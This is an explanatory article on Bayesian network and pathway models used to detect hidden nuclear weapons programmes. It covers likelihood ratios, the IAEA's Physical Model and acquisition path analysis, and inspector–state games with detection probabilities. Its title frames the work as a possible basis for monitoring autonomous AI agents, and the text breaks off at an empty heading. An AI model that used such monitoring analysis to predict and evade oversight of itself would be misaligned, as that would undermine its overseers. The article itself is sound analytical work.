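# Bayesian network and pathway models of nuclear weapons programmes, and whether one could be built for autonomous AI agents

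## How a pathway model turns scattered signs into a probability

A pathway model maps the steps and alternative routes by which an actor could reach a goal. In the nuclear case, the goal is a weapon and the actor is usually a state that has promised not to build one. Analysts can rarely observe such a programme directly, so they rely on signs such as import records, satellite photographs of a new building, or a group of physicists who stop publishing. A pathway model links each sign to a step in the programme, and the more mathematical models also combine the signs into a probability.

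Much of this work goes back to a change in inspection in the early 1990s. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use, had concentrated on the material and sites that states declared to it. Then undeclared material and activities were found in some states under full safeguards, and in 1993 the agency set out to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct. Inspectors can check correctness mostly by counting what a state has listed, but to check completeness they have to reason from indirect evidence about what it left out. The concern is an undeclared programme, meaning development that an actor hides from those entitled, under an agreement or law, to know of it.

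It is an open question whether the same method could work for autonomous agents, meaning AI systems that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction. The nuclear models are the obvious place to start, because people have built several and tested them on cases where the answer is known.

### What a weapons programme looks like from outside

Broadly, a weapons programme has five stages. First, a government decides that it wants a weapon, or at least the option of one. Second, it obtains source material, usually uranium. Third, it turns this into material that a weapon can use, either by enriching uranium or by making plutonium in a reactor and separating it from the spent fuel (reprocessing). Fourth, it works on the weapon itself. Fifth, it tests or deploys the weapon.

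The map branches because states can take shortcuts. The routes in the National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) include diverting material from a declared plant, drawing on old undeclared stocks, and receiving material or whole weapons from another state.

Most routes leave signs because a complete programme is a large undertaking, even for an advanced state. The National Research Council judges that the plants that make weapons-usable material are generally the easiest part to detect. Satellites can spot uranium mines and mills. A reactor that makes plutonium is big, and infrared sensors can detect the heat it gives off. A small centrifuge enrichment plant is much easier to hide, final assembly needs no distinctive building, and finished weapons in storage emit almost nothing that an outsider could measure. The best hope of detecting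 these is that someone who knows about them will disclose them.

So the evidence is concentrated around the middle of the map, and a lack of evidence is more informative at some steps than at others. Finding no sign of a reactor is decent evidence that there isn't one, but finding no sign of a stored weapon does little to rule one out.

A weapons programme is also harder to detect inside a large civil nuclear industry, which imports equipment and puts up buildings too. Nearly every sign has an innocent explanation, and we can use the arithmetic below to track how plausible that explanation is.

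### Odds, and what one sign is worth

An indicator is an observable fact that is more likely if a given activity is under way than if it is not. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a piece of evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, Jack Zlotnick gives the example of foreign troops moving to a border. If an analyst thinks the move is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it is not, the ratio is 2. A fact that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and is useless as an indicator, even if it looks suspicious.

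The ratio acts on a prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the analyst takes the evidence into account, and yields a posterior, the probability afterwards. The rule that connects them is Bayes' theorem, and it is simplest in odds. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 5% becomes 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. To go back, divide the odds by one plus the odds. Then:

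posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Suppose an analyst gives a prior probability of 5% to the hypothesis that an invented state with a modest civil nuclear sector is running an undeclared enrichment programme. Customs data then show imports of precision machine tools, which the analyst judges six times as probable if there is a programme as if there is not. This raises the odds from 1:19 to 6:19, and the probability from 5% to 24%. A satellite photograph then shows a large new workshop with a heavy power supply, which the analyst judges four times as probable if there is a programme. The odds become 24:19, a probability of 56%. Two signs that are each far from conclusive have together moved the hypothesis from unlikely to slightly more likely than not.

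The result depends heavily on the prior probability. With a prior of 1%, the same two signs give 20%, and with a prior of 20%, they give 86%. Orloff and Bloom (2022) illustrate this in *Bayesian Updating*, a set of MIT course notes, with Marfan syndrome, a genetic disease that they estimate affects one person in 15,000. Two of its signs have ratios of 10 and 9, for a combined factor of 90, but a person with both signs still has only about a 0.6% chance of having the disease. Similarly, the National Research Council notes that when a state declares a smaller stock than inspectors estimate, how they interpret the gap depends on how likely they already thought cheating was.

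Zlotnick, a CIA analyst who took part in the agency's trials of the method, liked how it divided the work. The analyst judges how likely each piece of evidence would be, first if the hypothesis were true and then if it were false, and arithmetic is used to combine these judgements. Zlotnick cites findings by psychologists that people are generally better at judging single items than at summing up a body of evidence. He also records the usual complaint that analysts will never agree on the exact figure. The usual reply is that analysts disagree just as much when they write in words, but the disagreement is harder to see.

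### When two signs share a cause

The 56% assumes that the two signs are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the hypothesis is true, seeing one sign doesn't change the probability of the other. Orloff and Bloom show that we can multiply the ratios only if this holds.

Suppose the invented state is expanding its civil aerospace industry. Aerospace firms buy precision machine tools and build large workshops that use a lot of power. If there is no weapons programme, the imports suggest that aerospace is growing, so the workshop is hardly a surprise. Say that the workshop, coming after the imports, has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. The odds of a weapons programme then rise from 6:19 to 9:19, which is a probability of 32% instead of 56%, and the analyst concludes "probably not" instead of "probably" from the same facts.

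Zlotnick found this problem with invasion warnings. By the time a big power moves troops towards a small neighbour, weeks of threats have already ruled out a calm outcome. The remaining alternative to invasion is that the big power applies heavy pressure but stops short of war. Troop movements are almost as likely in that case as before a real invasion, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and evidence that looks damning in hindsight did little to help analysts at the time.

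In a Bayesian network, the analyst has to write down which assumption is in force. The network is a diagram of uncertain quantities joined by arrows that may not form a loop, with a probability table for each quantity. From these, a program can compute the probability of any quantity given evidence on the others. *Utility of Social Modeling in Assessment of a State's Propensity for Nuclear* (Coles, Dalton and colleagues, 2011), a report from the US Department of Energy's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), describes the standard method. A quantity with no arrow pointing to it gets a prior. Every other quantity gets a conditional probability table, which lists the probabilities of its values under each combination of values of the quantities that point to it. A missing arrow matters as much as a drawn one because it asserts independence. The same laboratory's *Assessing State Nuclear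 Weapons Proliferation* includes this point in its definition of a network.

Drawn the simple way, the invented case has a box for the programme with one arrow to the imports and one to the workshop. Nothing else connects the two signs, so their ratios multiply and the network returns 56%. Now add a box for aerospace expansion, with a prior of 25% and its own arrows to both signs. The tables might look like this:

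| Weapons programme? | Aerospace expanding? | Probability of the imports | Probability of the workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes or no | 60% | 90% |
| No | Yes | 34% | 69% |
| No | No | 2% | 7% |

Taken alone, each sign has the same likelihood ratio as before. The imports have a probability of 60% with a programme and 0.25 × 34% + 0.75 × 2% = 10% without one, a ratio of 6. For the workshop, the probabilities are 90% and 22.5%, a ratio of 4. But once the imports have turned up, the probability that aerospace is expanding, if there is no programme, rises from 25% to 85%. This raises the workshop's probability without a programme to about 60%, so the extra box and its two arrows reduce the workshop's ratio from 4 to 1.5.

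A pathway model also shows what to investigate next, which a list of ratios alone would not. Here it is the aerospace ministry, because the probability of a weapons programme falls to 11% if the analyst confirms that aerospace is expanding and rises to 95% if it turns out not to be.

The direction of an arrow also matters, because getting it wrong can make evidence raise a probability it should lower, or the reverse. In 1962 President Kennedy publicly warned Moscow against putting missiles in Cuba. He presumably hoped to deter the Soviet leadership, in which case the warnings should lower the odds that missiles were on their way. A mechanical analyst would raise the odds, arguing that a president is more likely to issue such warnings if missiles are coming. Zlotnick calls the warnings causal evidence because they act on the decision, whereas a symptom follows from it. In a proliferation network,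 a rival's arsenal may push a state towards a weapon, while machine-tool imports follow the decision to build one.

Modellers sometimes reverse the arrows to keep the tables small, since a quantity with thirteen yes-or-no causes needs a table of 8,192 lines. Coles and colleagues had thirteen factors bearing on a state's motivation to seek weapons. Their causal version used intermediate boxes to keep the tables manageable. In the version they preferred, they reversed the arrows, so that each factor became an indicator with motivation as its only parent, which made the tables much easier to fill in. This version assumes that the thirteen indicators are independent of one another once we know the motivation. That is hard to believe, because the indicators for a state's disputes, its rivalries and the stability of its region all draw on records of armed conflict. Such a network is likely to count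 the same conflict more than once.

### Will it, by which route, and how far along

Nuclear models put different questions in the top box, so readers can easily mistake the answer to one question for the answer to another.

Some models estimate whether a state will seek weapons at all. The PNNL networks do this mostly from political and economic evidence (alliances, trade and the type of government), along with measures of technical capability.

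Other models map the routes open to a state without considering its intentions. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines an acquisition path as a sequence of steps by which a state could acquire one significant quantity of material suitable for a weapon. A significant quantity is the approximate amount from which the possibility of making one nuclear explosive device cannot be ruled out. In the glossary's example, a state diverts declared spent fuel, reprocesses it at a declared plant without reporting it, and converts the plutonium to metal at a hidden site. The agency lists and assesses the plausible paths in a procedure called acquisition path analysis. This draws on its Physical Model, which describes the technical steps of the fuel cycle and gives indicators for each. The IAEA states that the analysis involves no judgement about whether the state intends to follow any of the paths.

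A third group of models estimates how far a programme has got. The evidence is mostly physical, and the networks in PNNL's *Developing a Validation Methodology for Expert-Informed Bayesian Network Models Supporting Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2014) combine expertise in the fuel cycle, construction and satellite imagery to assess it. These estimates become outdated, because evidence about what a government was doing in January bears less on what it is doing in February. Zlotnick thought analysts would have to keep reducing the weight they gave to older evidence.

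A short route to a weapon is weak evidence that a state wants one. Coles and colleagues mention Switzerland as a country that may have the expertise for a weapon but not the interest. Pathway models can still be combined with models of intent. The 5% prior in the invented case, for example, could come from a model of which states seek weapons. But industrial capability would be counted twice if it had already raised that prior and was then used again as an indicator of enrichment.

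Official monitoring has mostly left out motive. According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2023), it now focuses on validating declarations, deterring diversion and detecting undeclared activities. The report suggests extending it to a state's motivation and early capability, while there might still be time to dissuade that state.

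### Three ways to test a model

Modellers use the word "validation" for several exercises that differ a great deal in how much they prove.

The most common way to test a pathway model is to run it on a past case whose outcome is known and compare its answer with what happened. In Zlotnick's account, an honest tester gathers only the evidence that was available before the outcome, reads the old estimates, and sets the likelihood ratios as analysts of the time would have set them. Coles and colleagues call their version "back-casting". They gave the model a state's data for a past year and compared the result with the category that two political scientists, Singh and Way, had assigned to that state: not interested, exploring, pursuing or acquiring. The test's weak point is hindsight, which can enter before the ratios are set, when the network is drawn. Someone drawing a network for a country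 whose history is well known will tend to include boxes for exactly the things that happened there.

*The Lifecycle of Bayesian Network Models Developed for Multi-Source Signature Assessment* describes another check, which tests how far one PNNL network helps non-experts reach conclusions similar to those of proliferation specialists. This is a sensible test if the aim is to share scarce expertise across an office. It cannot show that the specialists are right, and where specialists also filled in the network's probability tables, agreement mostly confirms that the network reproduces the judgements they put into it.

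The demanding test of a model is to predict cases that were not used to build it. Live cases, whose outcomes are not yet known, rule out hindsight, but Zlotnick recognised that the status quo nearly always continues. If 5% of states have a programme, a model that always predicts "no" is right 95% of the time but useless for warning. Analysts would need a great many live tests to collect a few surprises, and those would still be too few to settle whether the model works.

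Testing a model on past cases held back from its construction is quicker, but those cases are rarely fully independent of the model. Coles and colleagues first planned to learn all their probabilities from historical data. That proved infeasible, so they relied on expert judgement for the conditional tables, partly because they wanted to keep the data for validation. But the same data supplied the base rates, and their experts knew the history of proliferation well. So few states have ever tried to build a weapon that it is hard to find a case that has influenced neither the data nor the experts. The National Academies expect the supply of data to limit advanced analysis in this field. They note that developers currently build their methods on rich data from US test beds, so it is unclear how well those methods would work on a foreign programme that nobody has measured.

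## The IAEA's map of acquisition paths

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq uncovered a nuclear weapons programme that ordinary safeguards had missed. In *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, Listner, Canty and colleagues call the changes in safeguards since then an obvious consequence of this failure. The first big change was Programme 93+2, which began in 1993 and aimed to verify that states' declarations were complete. Analysts now had to interpret trade records and scientific papers as well as inspection reports, so they needed an agreed account of what an undeclared activity would look like. The IAEA drafted this account, called the Physical Model, in the late 1990s with experts from its member states.

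### An encyclopaedia of the fuel cycle

*Reorganizing the Physical Model to Enhance Its Value to the IAEA* (Reed and Feldman, 2021) compares the Physical Model to an encyclopaedia, which covers its subject broadly but can't replace a specialist. The model has a separate volume for each major step of the fuel cycle, such as enrichment. Each volume has chapters on the types of process that can perform the step, divided into sections on particular processes. For each process, the model lists the equipment, materials and techniques that point to it. The lists go well beyond what a state has to declare, because they include research and dual-use goods (those with both ordinary industrial and nuclear uses).

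A state evaluation group, the IAEA team that reviews all the information about one state, can compare its findings with these lists. If a state declares a laboratory but has bought enough equipment for a factory, for instance, the group can ask why. Analysts also use terms from the lists to search trade data and publications. Reed and Feldman want the agency to add terms in other languages, since a country's engineers may not use the literal translation of "reactor".

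### What a "strong" indicator is worth

The Physical Model grades each indicator as strong, medium or weak. It matters a good deal what these words mean, and published accounts differ.

According to Reed and Feldman, agency staff and consultants grade an indicator by how specific it is to one step of the fuel cycle. *The potential of open source information in supporting Acquisition Pathway Analysis*, by Renda, Kim and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives a stricter, logical definition. A strong indicator is both necessary and sufficient for the activity, a medium one is necessary but not sufficient, and a weak one is neither. Both sources cite the same paper for their definitions, written by two IAEA staff members, Liu and Morsy.

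We can translate the logical version into likelihood ratios. A strong indicator is both necessary and sufficient, so its probability is 100% when the activity is under way and zero otherwise. Its ratio is therefore infinite, and finding it proves that the activity is under way. A medium indicator is necessary but not sufficient. If it also appears in a fifth of the states without the activity, its ratio is 5. Showing that either kind of indicator is absent would rule the activity out, but failing to find it is much weaker evidence.

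Very few real signs are so clear-cut. On the specificity version, a grade roughly measures how rare the sign is elsewhere in the fuel cycle, but not how likely it is to appear if the activity is going on. Reed and Feldman think this likelihood is missing and propose adding it as "intrinsic importance". Their example is a centrifuge part that manufacturers can make from either of two materials, so an analyst who finds no trace of one material has learned little.

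They would also add a grade for relevance to nuclear work in general. Uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuge plants process, is also used in other enrichment methods and other steps of the fuel cycle. Finding it is therefore weak evidence of which step a state is carrying out, but any inspector who found it unexpectedly would want to know why it was there. In Bayesian terms, the same sign has a low likelihood ratio for one hypothesis and a high one for another, and a single grade can't express both. A single grade also can't be right for every country, as the aerospace example showed.

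*Synthesis and evaluation analysis of the indicator information in nuclear safeguards applications* (Ruan, Liu and Carchon, 2002) proposed a method for combining these grades using verbal ratings. The method divides a state's nuclear activities into layers, following the Physical Model, and builds an overall assessment from the lowest layer up. This avoids false precision, but it doesn't produce the posterior probability that a Bayesian network would.

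Reed and Feldman also want the Physical Model reorganised by phase. It mostly describes plants already running at industrial scale, but inspectors would much rather catch a hidden plant while the state is still building it. The signs differ between the two phases. A machine that makes centrifuge parts suggests that a state is preparing a plant, but inspectors wouldn't expect to find it in a finished one. Reed and Feldman would describe each process before, during and after operation, and let an indicator's strength vary between phases. They expect this to help inspectors estimate how long a state would need to get a plant running, which is the weakest part of the next procedure.

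### From indicators to paths

Acquisition path analysis starts from the Physical Model's map of the fuel cycle and identifies the routes through it that are open to a particular state. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) gives the example of a state with a declared uranium conversion plant and a declared research reactor. On one path, the state diverts uranium from the plant, makes it into targets at a hidden site, irradiates them in the declared reactor without reporting it, and separates the resulting plutonium at a hidden site.

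The agency then sets a technical objective for each step, such as detecting the diversion or the hidden reprocessing. Inspectors previously worked from a standard list of activities for each type of facility. That list was also based on path analysis, but it didn't mention the objectives, and the IAEA admits that its staff came to focus on completing the activities rather than on their purpose.

A step can take four forms, and the example uses the first three:

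- **Diversion of declared material.** Nearly any state with a nuclear industry could manage this. The best evidence comes from checking the state's own declarations.
- **Misuse of a declared facility.** The existing plant limits what a state can do quickly. Renda and colleagues note that a state that owns the technology will probably find it easier to modify a plant than a state that merely uses it.
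- **An undeclared facility.** Here there is no existing plant to set limits. Analysts depend heavily on publications, trade data and satellite images, all of which the state can manipulate.
- **Illicit import.** The state obtains nuclear material from abroad without declaring it, so the relevant evidence could be anywhere in the world.

Renda and colleagues also list a fifth, the domestic production of uranium or thorium that is not yet pure enough to fall under full safeguards.

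The analysis has four stages. The state evaluation group first collects what it knows about the state's past, present and planned nuclear activities. It then identifies and draws the technically plausible paths, assesses whether the state has the technical ability to carry out each step, and estimates how long each path would take. A path counts as technically plausible if the state could use it to acquire at least one significant quantity of weapons-usable material within five years. The group therefore needs a rough time estimate for each path in the second stage, before it makes a proper one in the fourth.

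This requires the group to know what the state's ordinary industry can do. The IAEA has assessed states' industrial capabilities since the early 2000s, partly to estimate how long a state would need to build a hidden plant, according to *Assessing States' Industrial Capabilities in Support of Safeguards State Evaluation* (2021).

The agency characterises paths by how easily and quickly the state could complete them, then ranks the technical objectives to decide where inspectors should spend their time. An objective gets a higher priority if it concerns material close to weapons-usable or lies on many paths. The agency also considers whether it can address the objective effectively. By 2014 it had tailored approaches in place for 53 states, though it was still updating them to follow this procedure.

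In *Acquisition Path Analysis as a Collaborative Activity* (Nakao, Elgebaly and colleagues, 2014), IAEA staff who had tried the procedure reported difficulties with it. They proposed supporting software and clearer forms for assessing the steps. Several groups outside the agency were already working on formal versions of the procedure.

### The state as a graph

The most fully developed version comes from Listner and colleagues, most of them at the Jülich research centre in Germany. They turn the Physical Model into a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is a form of nuclear material, and each arrow is a process that turns one form into another. An arrow here means only that a country could get from one material to the next, whereas an arrow in a Bayesian network shows how one probability depends on another.

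Every arrow belongs to one of the four kinds of step. If a state has no declared enrichment plant, the analyst deletes the arrows for misusing one. The arrows for hidden enrichment stay in every state's graph, because the analyst cannot assume that any state is incapable of it.

Experts grade each remaining arrow for technical difficulty, time and cost, from 0 (very attractive to the state) to 3 (very unattractive). The arrow's weight is the average of the three grades, and the length of a path is the sum of the weights along it:

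weight of step e: wₑ = (difficulty + time + cost) / 3

length of path i: lᵢ = sum of wₑ over its steps

A program uses a standard algorithm called depth-first search to find every route from the starting point to weapons-usable material, then sorts the routes by length. It keeps even the long routes at this stage, because a state that expects inspectors to watch the easiest path might prefer a harder one.

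The value of succeeding along a path is its length compared with that of the shortest path, l₁:

dᵢ = l₁ / lᵢ

Suppose a path has two steps, with grades of 0, 1 and 2 for the first and 2, 3 and 1 for the second. Averaging each step's grades gives weights of 1 and 2, which add up to a path length of 3. If the state's shortest path has a length of 1.5, this one is worth 0.5. Averaging is convenient but crude, because it assumes that a cheap step can make up for a difficult one, but a state without the engineers for a step can't get past it by saving money elsewhere.

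The inspectorate's side of the model consists of technical objectives, each with a cost and a probability of missing the step it is meant to detect. To find the probability that a combination of objectives j misses the whole of path i, Listner and colleagues multiply the individual probabilities:

βᵢⱼ = product of the non-detection probabilities along the path

If a path has two steps and inspectors have a 50% chance of missing each, they miss both 25% of the time, assuming the misses are independent. But if one piece of deception hides both steps, for example because they are in the same concealed building, the figure could be as high as 50%. An analyst who wrongly assumes independence will overestimate the chance of detecting long hidden paths.

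### Finding the equilibrium

The third stage is a game between the state and the inspectorate. In the table, the state's payoff comes first and the inspectorate's second.

| | No alarm | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| State complies | 0, 0 | −f, −e |
| State follows path i | dᵢ, −c | −b, −a |

The state likes success best and being caught least, with a false alarm in between and somewhat worse than quiet compliance. The inspectorate's worst outcome is a violation it misses (−c), followed by a violation it detects (−a) and then a false alarm (−e). If the state takes path i, the expected payoffs are:

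state: dᵢβᵢⱼ − b(1 − βᵢⱼ)

inspectorate: −cβᵢⱼ − a(1 − βᵢⱼ)

If it complies, and α is the probability of a false alarm, the state expects −fα and the inspectorate −eα.

The program then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither side could do better by changing only its own. Listner and colleagues find it with the Lemke–Howson algorithm, a standard method for two-player games. They set c to 1 and define the effectiveness of safeguards as 100% plus the inspectorate's equilibrium payoff. Effectiveness is 0% if the state cheats with no chance of detection, and 100% if it complies and there are no false alarms. An analyst can repeat the calculation under different budget limits to find the cheapest set of objectives that achieves a given effectiveness.

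A game with two paths shows why the equilibrium is useful. Suppose path A is worth 10 to a state, path B is worth 6, and compliance is worth 0. Being caught carries a penalty of 10. The inspectorate can inspect only one path at a time. It has a 0.9 probability of detecting activity on that path and no chance of detecting activity on the other.

Let p be the share of the time that it inspects A. If the state takes path A, the inspectorate catches it with a probability of 0.9p. The state's expected payoff is:

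path A: 10(1 − 0.9p) − 10(0.9p) = 10 − 18p

path B: 6 − 16 × 0.9(1 − p) = 14.4p − 8.4

Path A is worse than compliance if p is above 10/18 (55.6%), and Path B is worse if p is below 8.4/14.4 (58.3%). The state therefore does best to comply when p is between these two figures.

| Share of inspections on A | State expects from A | State expects from B | State's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | −1.2 | Path A |
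| 57% | −0.3 | −0.2 | Comply |
| 62.5% | −1.3 | 0.6 | Path B |
| 100% | −8.0 | 6.0 | Path B |

Always inspecting the more attractive path fails because the state takes the other one. Splitting inspections evenly also fails, as does dividing them in proportion to the paths' value, which gives the more attractive path 62.5% of inspections. The inspectorate also has to choose at random each time, because a state that could predict the schedule would use whichever path was uninspected that day.

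The window exists because deterring the state from both paths takes slightly less detection probability than the inspectorate has. The chance of detection must exceed 10/20, or 50%, on path A and 6/16, or 37.5%, on path B. Together that makes 87.5%, and the inspectorate has 90% to divide between them. If it had only 85%, no split would deter the state from both paths. False alarms can also close the window, because they make compliance less attractive. A false alarm that lowers the state's payoff by 5 and occurs 5% of the time is enough.

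The answer is also very sensitive to how much the state minds being caught. In the game, the state's loss from being caught equals the value of the best path. Suppose the inspectorate instead assumes that it needs its traditional "high" detection level of 90% to deter a state from the best path. In the notation above, the path's value d₁ is 1, so the loss b must be only 1/9. Deterring the state from a path worth 0.6 then takes a detection probability of 84%, so an inspectorate with 90% to share between the two paths cannot deter the state from both.

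This is a problem for a procedure that is supposed to avoid judging states. If b is the same for everyone, the model treats a state that depends on foreign trade like one already under heavy sanctions. If b varies, the agency has to decide how much each government fears exposure, which comes close to the judgement about intentions that path analysis is meant to exclude. *Prioritizing Acquisition Pathways in the State Level Concept* (2012), a Los Alamos study, attempts a compromise by considering a state's capabilities, assumed strategies and observable behaviour, such as openness and cooperation, while trying to avoid subjective judgements about the state itself.

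Los Alamos also built a prototype program, which Miller, Schaffer and colleagues (2018) describe in *Capabilities of the Acquisition Path Analysis Tool (APAT)*. It draws the fuel cycle as a directed graph based on the Physical Model. The user attaches the information gathered about the state to the graph, and the program evaluates the plausible paths and ranks them by priority. It also has tools for planning the inspections. It is meant to make assessments more consistent and easier to follow, and to save inspectors' time. Niemeyer, Listner and colleagues (2015) report a trial of the Jülich method in *Formalizing Acquisition Path Analysis for the IAEA's State-Level Concept*. They entered an invented state's data in a spreadsheet, and a Python program listed and ranked the state's paths. A trial of this kind can show that the method runs but not that the ranking is right, because an invented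 state makes no actual choice of path to compare with the ranking.

### The missing detection probabilities

Inspectors can estimate how likely they are to detect a diversion from a declared facility, because they know what is there and how often they measure it. They have no such estimates for hidden facilities and illicit imports. A hidden facility could be anywhere in the country, and it isn't clear which signs would reveal it. Many people in the field considered it impossible to estimate the chance of detection in these cases. Listner and colleagues reply that the agency has to divide its budget between declared and undeclared activities anyway, and can't justify the division without some estimate. They offer four ways to make one.

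The simplest way to estimate detection rates for hidden facilities is by analogy. If the full set of measures at declared facilities detects 90% of violations, the modeller assumes that the full set of measures against hidden facilities does too, and that half the measures detect 45%. Listner and colleagues concede that these numbers are practically impossible to validate, but they can change whether the model predicts that a state will cheat. For example, if a path worth 0.4 runs through a hidden plant and b is 1/9, the state expects to lose 0.06 by following it at 90% detection, but to gain 0.17 at 45%.

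Their second suggestion is to use Bayes' theorem. An analyst calculates the probability of a hidden activity from the available indicators and raises an alarm if it passes a threshold. Simulating this many times shows how often the analyst would miss a real programme. Listner and colleagues say that the Physical Model can provide the probability of each indicator given the activity. That seems optimistic, because someone would have to convert the model's strong, medium and weak grades into probabilities. Experts would also have to estimate how often each indicator appears without the activity. Priors are harder still, because treating states equally would mean giving every state the same prior, which the group admits hardly reflects reality.

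A third option is to divide the number of past violations that went undetected by the number of all past violations. There are few past cases, and a worse problem is that an undetected violation is counted only if it comes to light later, so the method will tend to overstate how often inspectors detect violations.

The last method splits the analysts' work into five stages (planning, collecting, processing, analysing and disseminating) and estimates the chance of an error in each. If each stage independently has a 10% chance of losing the crucial information, the whole process misses 41% of programmes (1 − 0.9⁵). This is probably the most useful of the four methods for someone running an inspectorate, because it shows which stage to improve, but the five error probabilities are hard to estimate.

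A Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory report, *Standardizing Acquisition Path Analysis*, instead scores how susceptible a type of hidden facility is to detection, and combines this with a structured assessment of whether the state could build and run one. This is appealing because susceptibility depends mostly on the facility, whereas the probability of detection also depends on how well the agency's search works, which the agency can only partly control. But the score can only rank hidden facilities against each other, so someone would still have to convert it into a probability for use in the game.

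### When part of the fuel cycle is unknown

The methods described so far assume that the analyst knows which declared facilities the state has and roughly how they run. Stomps (2025), in *Evaluating Nuclear Fuel Cycles with Incomplete Knowledge*, considers what to do without this knowledge. He divides a fuel cycle model into three parts: the operating details of the facilities, the layout of the cycle, and the observable outputs. If only the outputs are unknown, a simulation can predict them, which he calls the forward problem. In the inference problem, the inputs are unknown and the analyst has to reason backwards from the outputs. For this he proposes a Bayesian analysis that estimates how likely particular paths are.

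An invented example shows how such an analysis might go. A simulation of a state's declared reactor predicts 100 units of spent fuel in storage, with a standard deviation of 3 because the analyst isn't sure how the reactor was run. On one suspected path, the state would have removed 6 units for a hidden plant. Inspectors measure 95. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this result is 3.8 times as probable if the state has taken that path as if it hasn't, which raises the probability that it has from a prior of 5% to 17%. If the analyst knew less about the reactor and the standard deviation were 6, the same measurement would be only 1.4 times as probable, and the probability would rise to only 7%.

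This makes better use of accounting data than the expert grades in the graph methods do, and it carries the uncertainty through to the answer. But it covers a narrower range of programmes, because Stomps considers hidden facilities that an analysis of material accounts could reveal, and those must draw on declared material. If a state mined its own uranium and kept the whole programme separate, the declared accounts would still balance. Analysts need evidence from outside the accounts to find such a programme, and the networks built at Texas A&M University use that kind of evidence to infer a state's route.

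### How long would it take?

The five-year test depends on an estimate of how fast a state could work. Kim, Renda and Cojazzi (2016), at the Joint Research Centre, reviewed the proposed methods and the historical record and concluded that these estimates can be very uncertain and subject to bias. If so, the agency may waste effort on infeasible paths or ignore feasible ones.

Renda and colleagues cite Montgomery and Mount's academic study of US intelligence estimates of foreign nuclear programmes. The study suggests that analysts have underestimated states' capabilities by margins comparable to the five-year limit, so a capability that analysts place more than five years away could already exist. Those analysts had secret sources as well as public ones, and Renda and colleagues see no reason why people working from public sources alone would do better.

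The errors have several causes. Engineers can estimate how long a project should take with given resources, but a government can change the resources. During the Second World War, the United States took on a project that would have taken nearly two decades in peacetime. It finished in less than half that time by speeding up the steps and running them in parallel, even though much of the physics was still unknown. Governments can also take longer than engineers estimate. A study of latency (how close a state is to being able to build a weapon) found that engineering estimates tended to be wrong for known programmes, because motives and institutional obstacles often mattered more. Britain's Blue Streak missile programme shows that even an advanced state can find a hard new technology unpredictable.

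Experts also disagree about how difficult the steps are. Renda and colleagues quote one view that all enrichment techniques require sophisticated technology in large, expensive facilities, and another that a country with little industry and no experience could build a small centrifuge plant. An analyst who accepts the first view will exclude paths that are plausible under the second.

A fixed cut-off makes this worse. Suppose an analyst estimates that a path would take seven years, but the true figure is equally likely to be anything from three to eleven. The path fails the five-year test and drops off the list, so nobody sets a technical objective for it, even though there is a 25% chance that the state could complete it in time. If the analyst reported that 25%, the agency could decide whether the path deserved some attention.

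The Jülich method is less prone to this error because it keeps hidden enrichment in every state's graph and time is only one of three grades. In the two-step path above, worsening one step's time grade by a full point changes the path's value only from 0.50 to 0.45. Because the grades are coarse, a mistake about time has little effect on the path's value, but a real change in how quickly a state could act would hardly affect it either.

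In an earlier report, Renda, Kim and Cojazzi (2015) proposed keeping path analysis but changing how analysts characterise the paths. They want a sounder basis for deciding that a path is technically plausible, and a formal treatment of how difficult each step is, separate from the state's abilities. They also want analysts to assess the uncertainty in the information they collect, and the agency to issue guidance on factors that may affect how long a path takes but that the current procedure omits. These changes seem sensible, but the last will be hard to reconcile with the agency's wish to stay objective. If motives and institutions explain much of the error, better estimates will have to include them, and they are far harder to assess even-handedly than a list of equipment.

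Algorithms might make the procedure more consistent, but Kim and colleagues say that replacing human judgement with them is contentious and needs to be assessed using evidence. One way to gather evidence would be to have an algorithm and a group of analysts each assess a past programme, then check whether each listed the route the state actually took and how close their time estimates were to the actual time.

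## The Texas A and M networks and nine past programmes

Researchers at Texas A&M University built a Bayesian network of the routes to a nuclear weapon, then ran it on past programmes to test whether it predicted the route each state took. The university's Nuclear Security Science and Policy Institute (NSSPI) began this work after the attacks of September 2001 and intended it to cover terrorist groups as well as states. According to NSSPI's *Terrorism Pathway Analysis and Assessments*, the aims were to predict an organisation's most likely route, show how new evidence changes the prediction, and judge how serious a threat the organisation poses.

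Freeman (2008), in *Bayesian network analysis of nuclear acquisitions*, started from the organisation's motives, which the IAEA leaves out of path analysis. The network uses these motives and the organisation's main resources to set a prior probability for each route, then updates the priors as the user adds evidence. In a few simple scenarios, the results matched intuition. Motives had more effect than resources on which route ranked highest, but less on the overall chance of success. Freeman acknowledged that the network can't account for deception or parallel weapons programmes, and that its results are only as accurate as the user's input.

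Three years later, Mella (2011), in *Pathways Analysis for State Proliferators*, added export-controlled dual-use goods to the network. Mella also rebuilt the boxes for a state's technical capability, international networking and infrastructure so that each combined several weighted characteristics of the state. Mella tested the network by running nine historical cases of proliferation through it over time and plotting the probabilities of the enrichment and weapon routes. Mella concluded that the network was verified because it "sufficiently modeled" the cases, but that nobody could ever truly validate a network of this type. In engineering, verification usually means checking that a program behaves as its designers intended, and validation means checking that it matches the world.

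Elmore's dissertation, *Dynamic Agent Based Modeling Using Bayesian Framework* (2014), then put the network inside a simulation called BANE, in which states and suppliers make their own choices. Elmore also ran the network on six historical programmes: France, South Africa, Iraq, Sweden, the Soviet Union and Pakistan (which Stanford researchers have also modelled over time). The dissertation gives the evidence entered at each date and the resulting probabilities, so it can be used to check how well this family of networks handles real cases.

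### Inside the network

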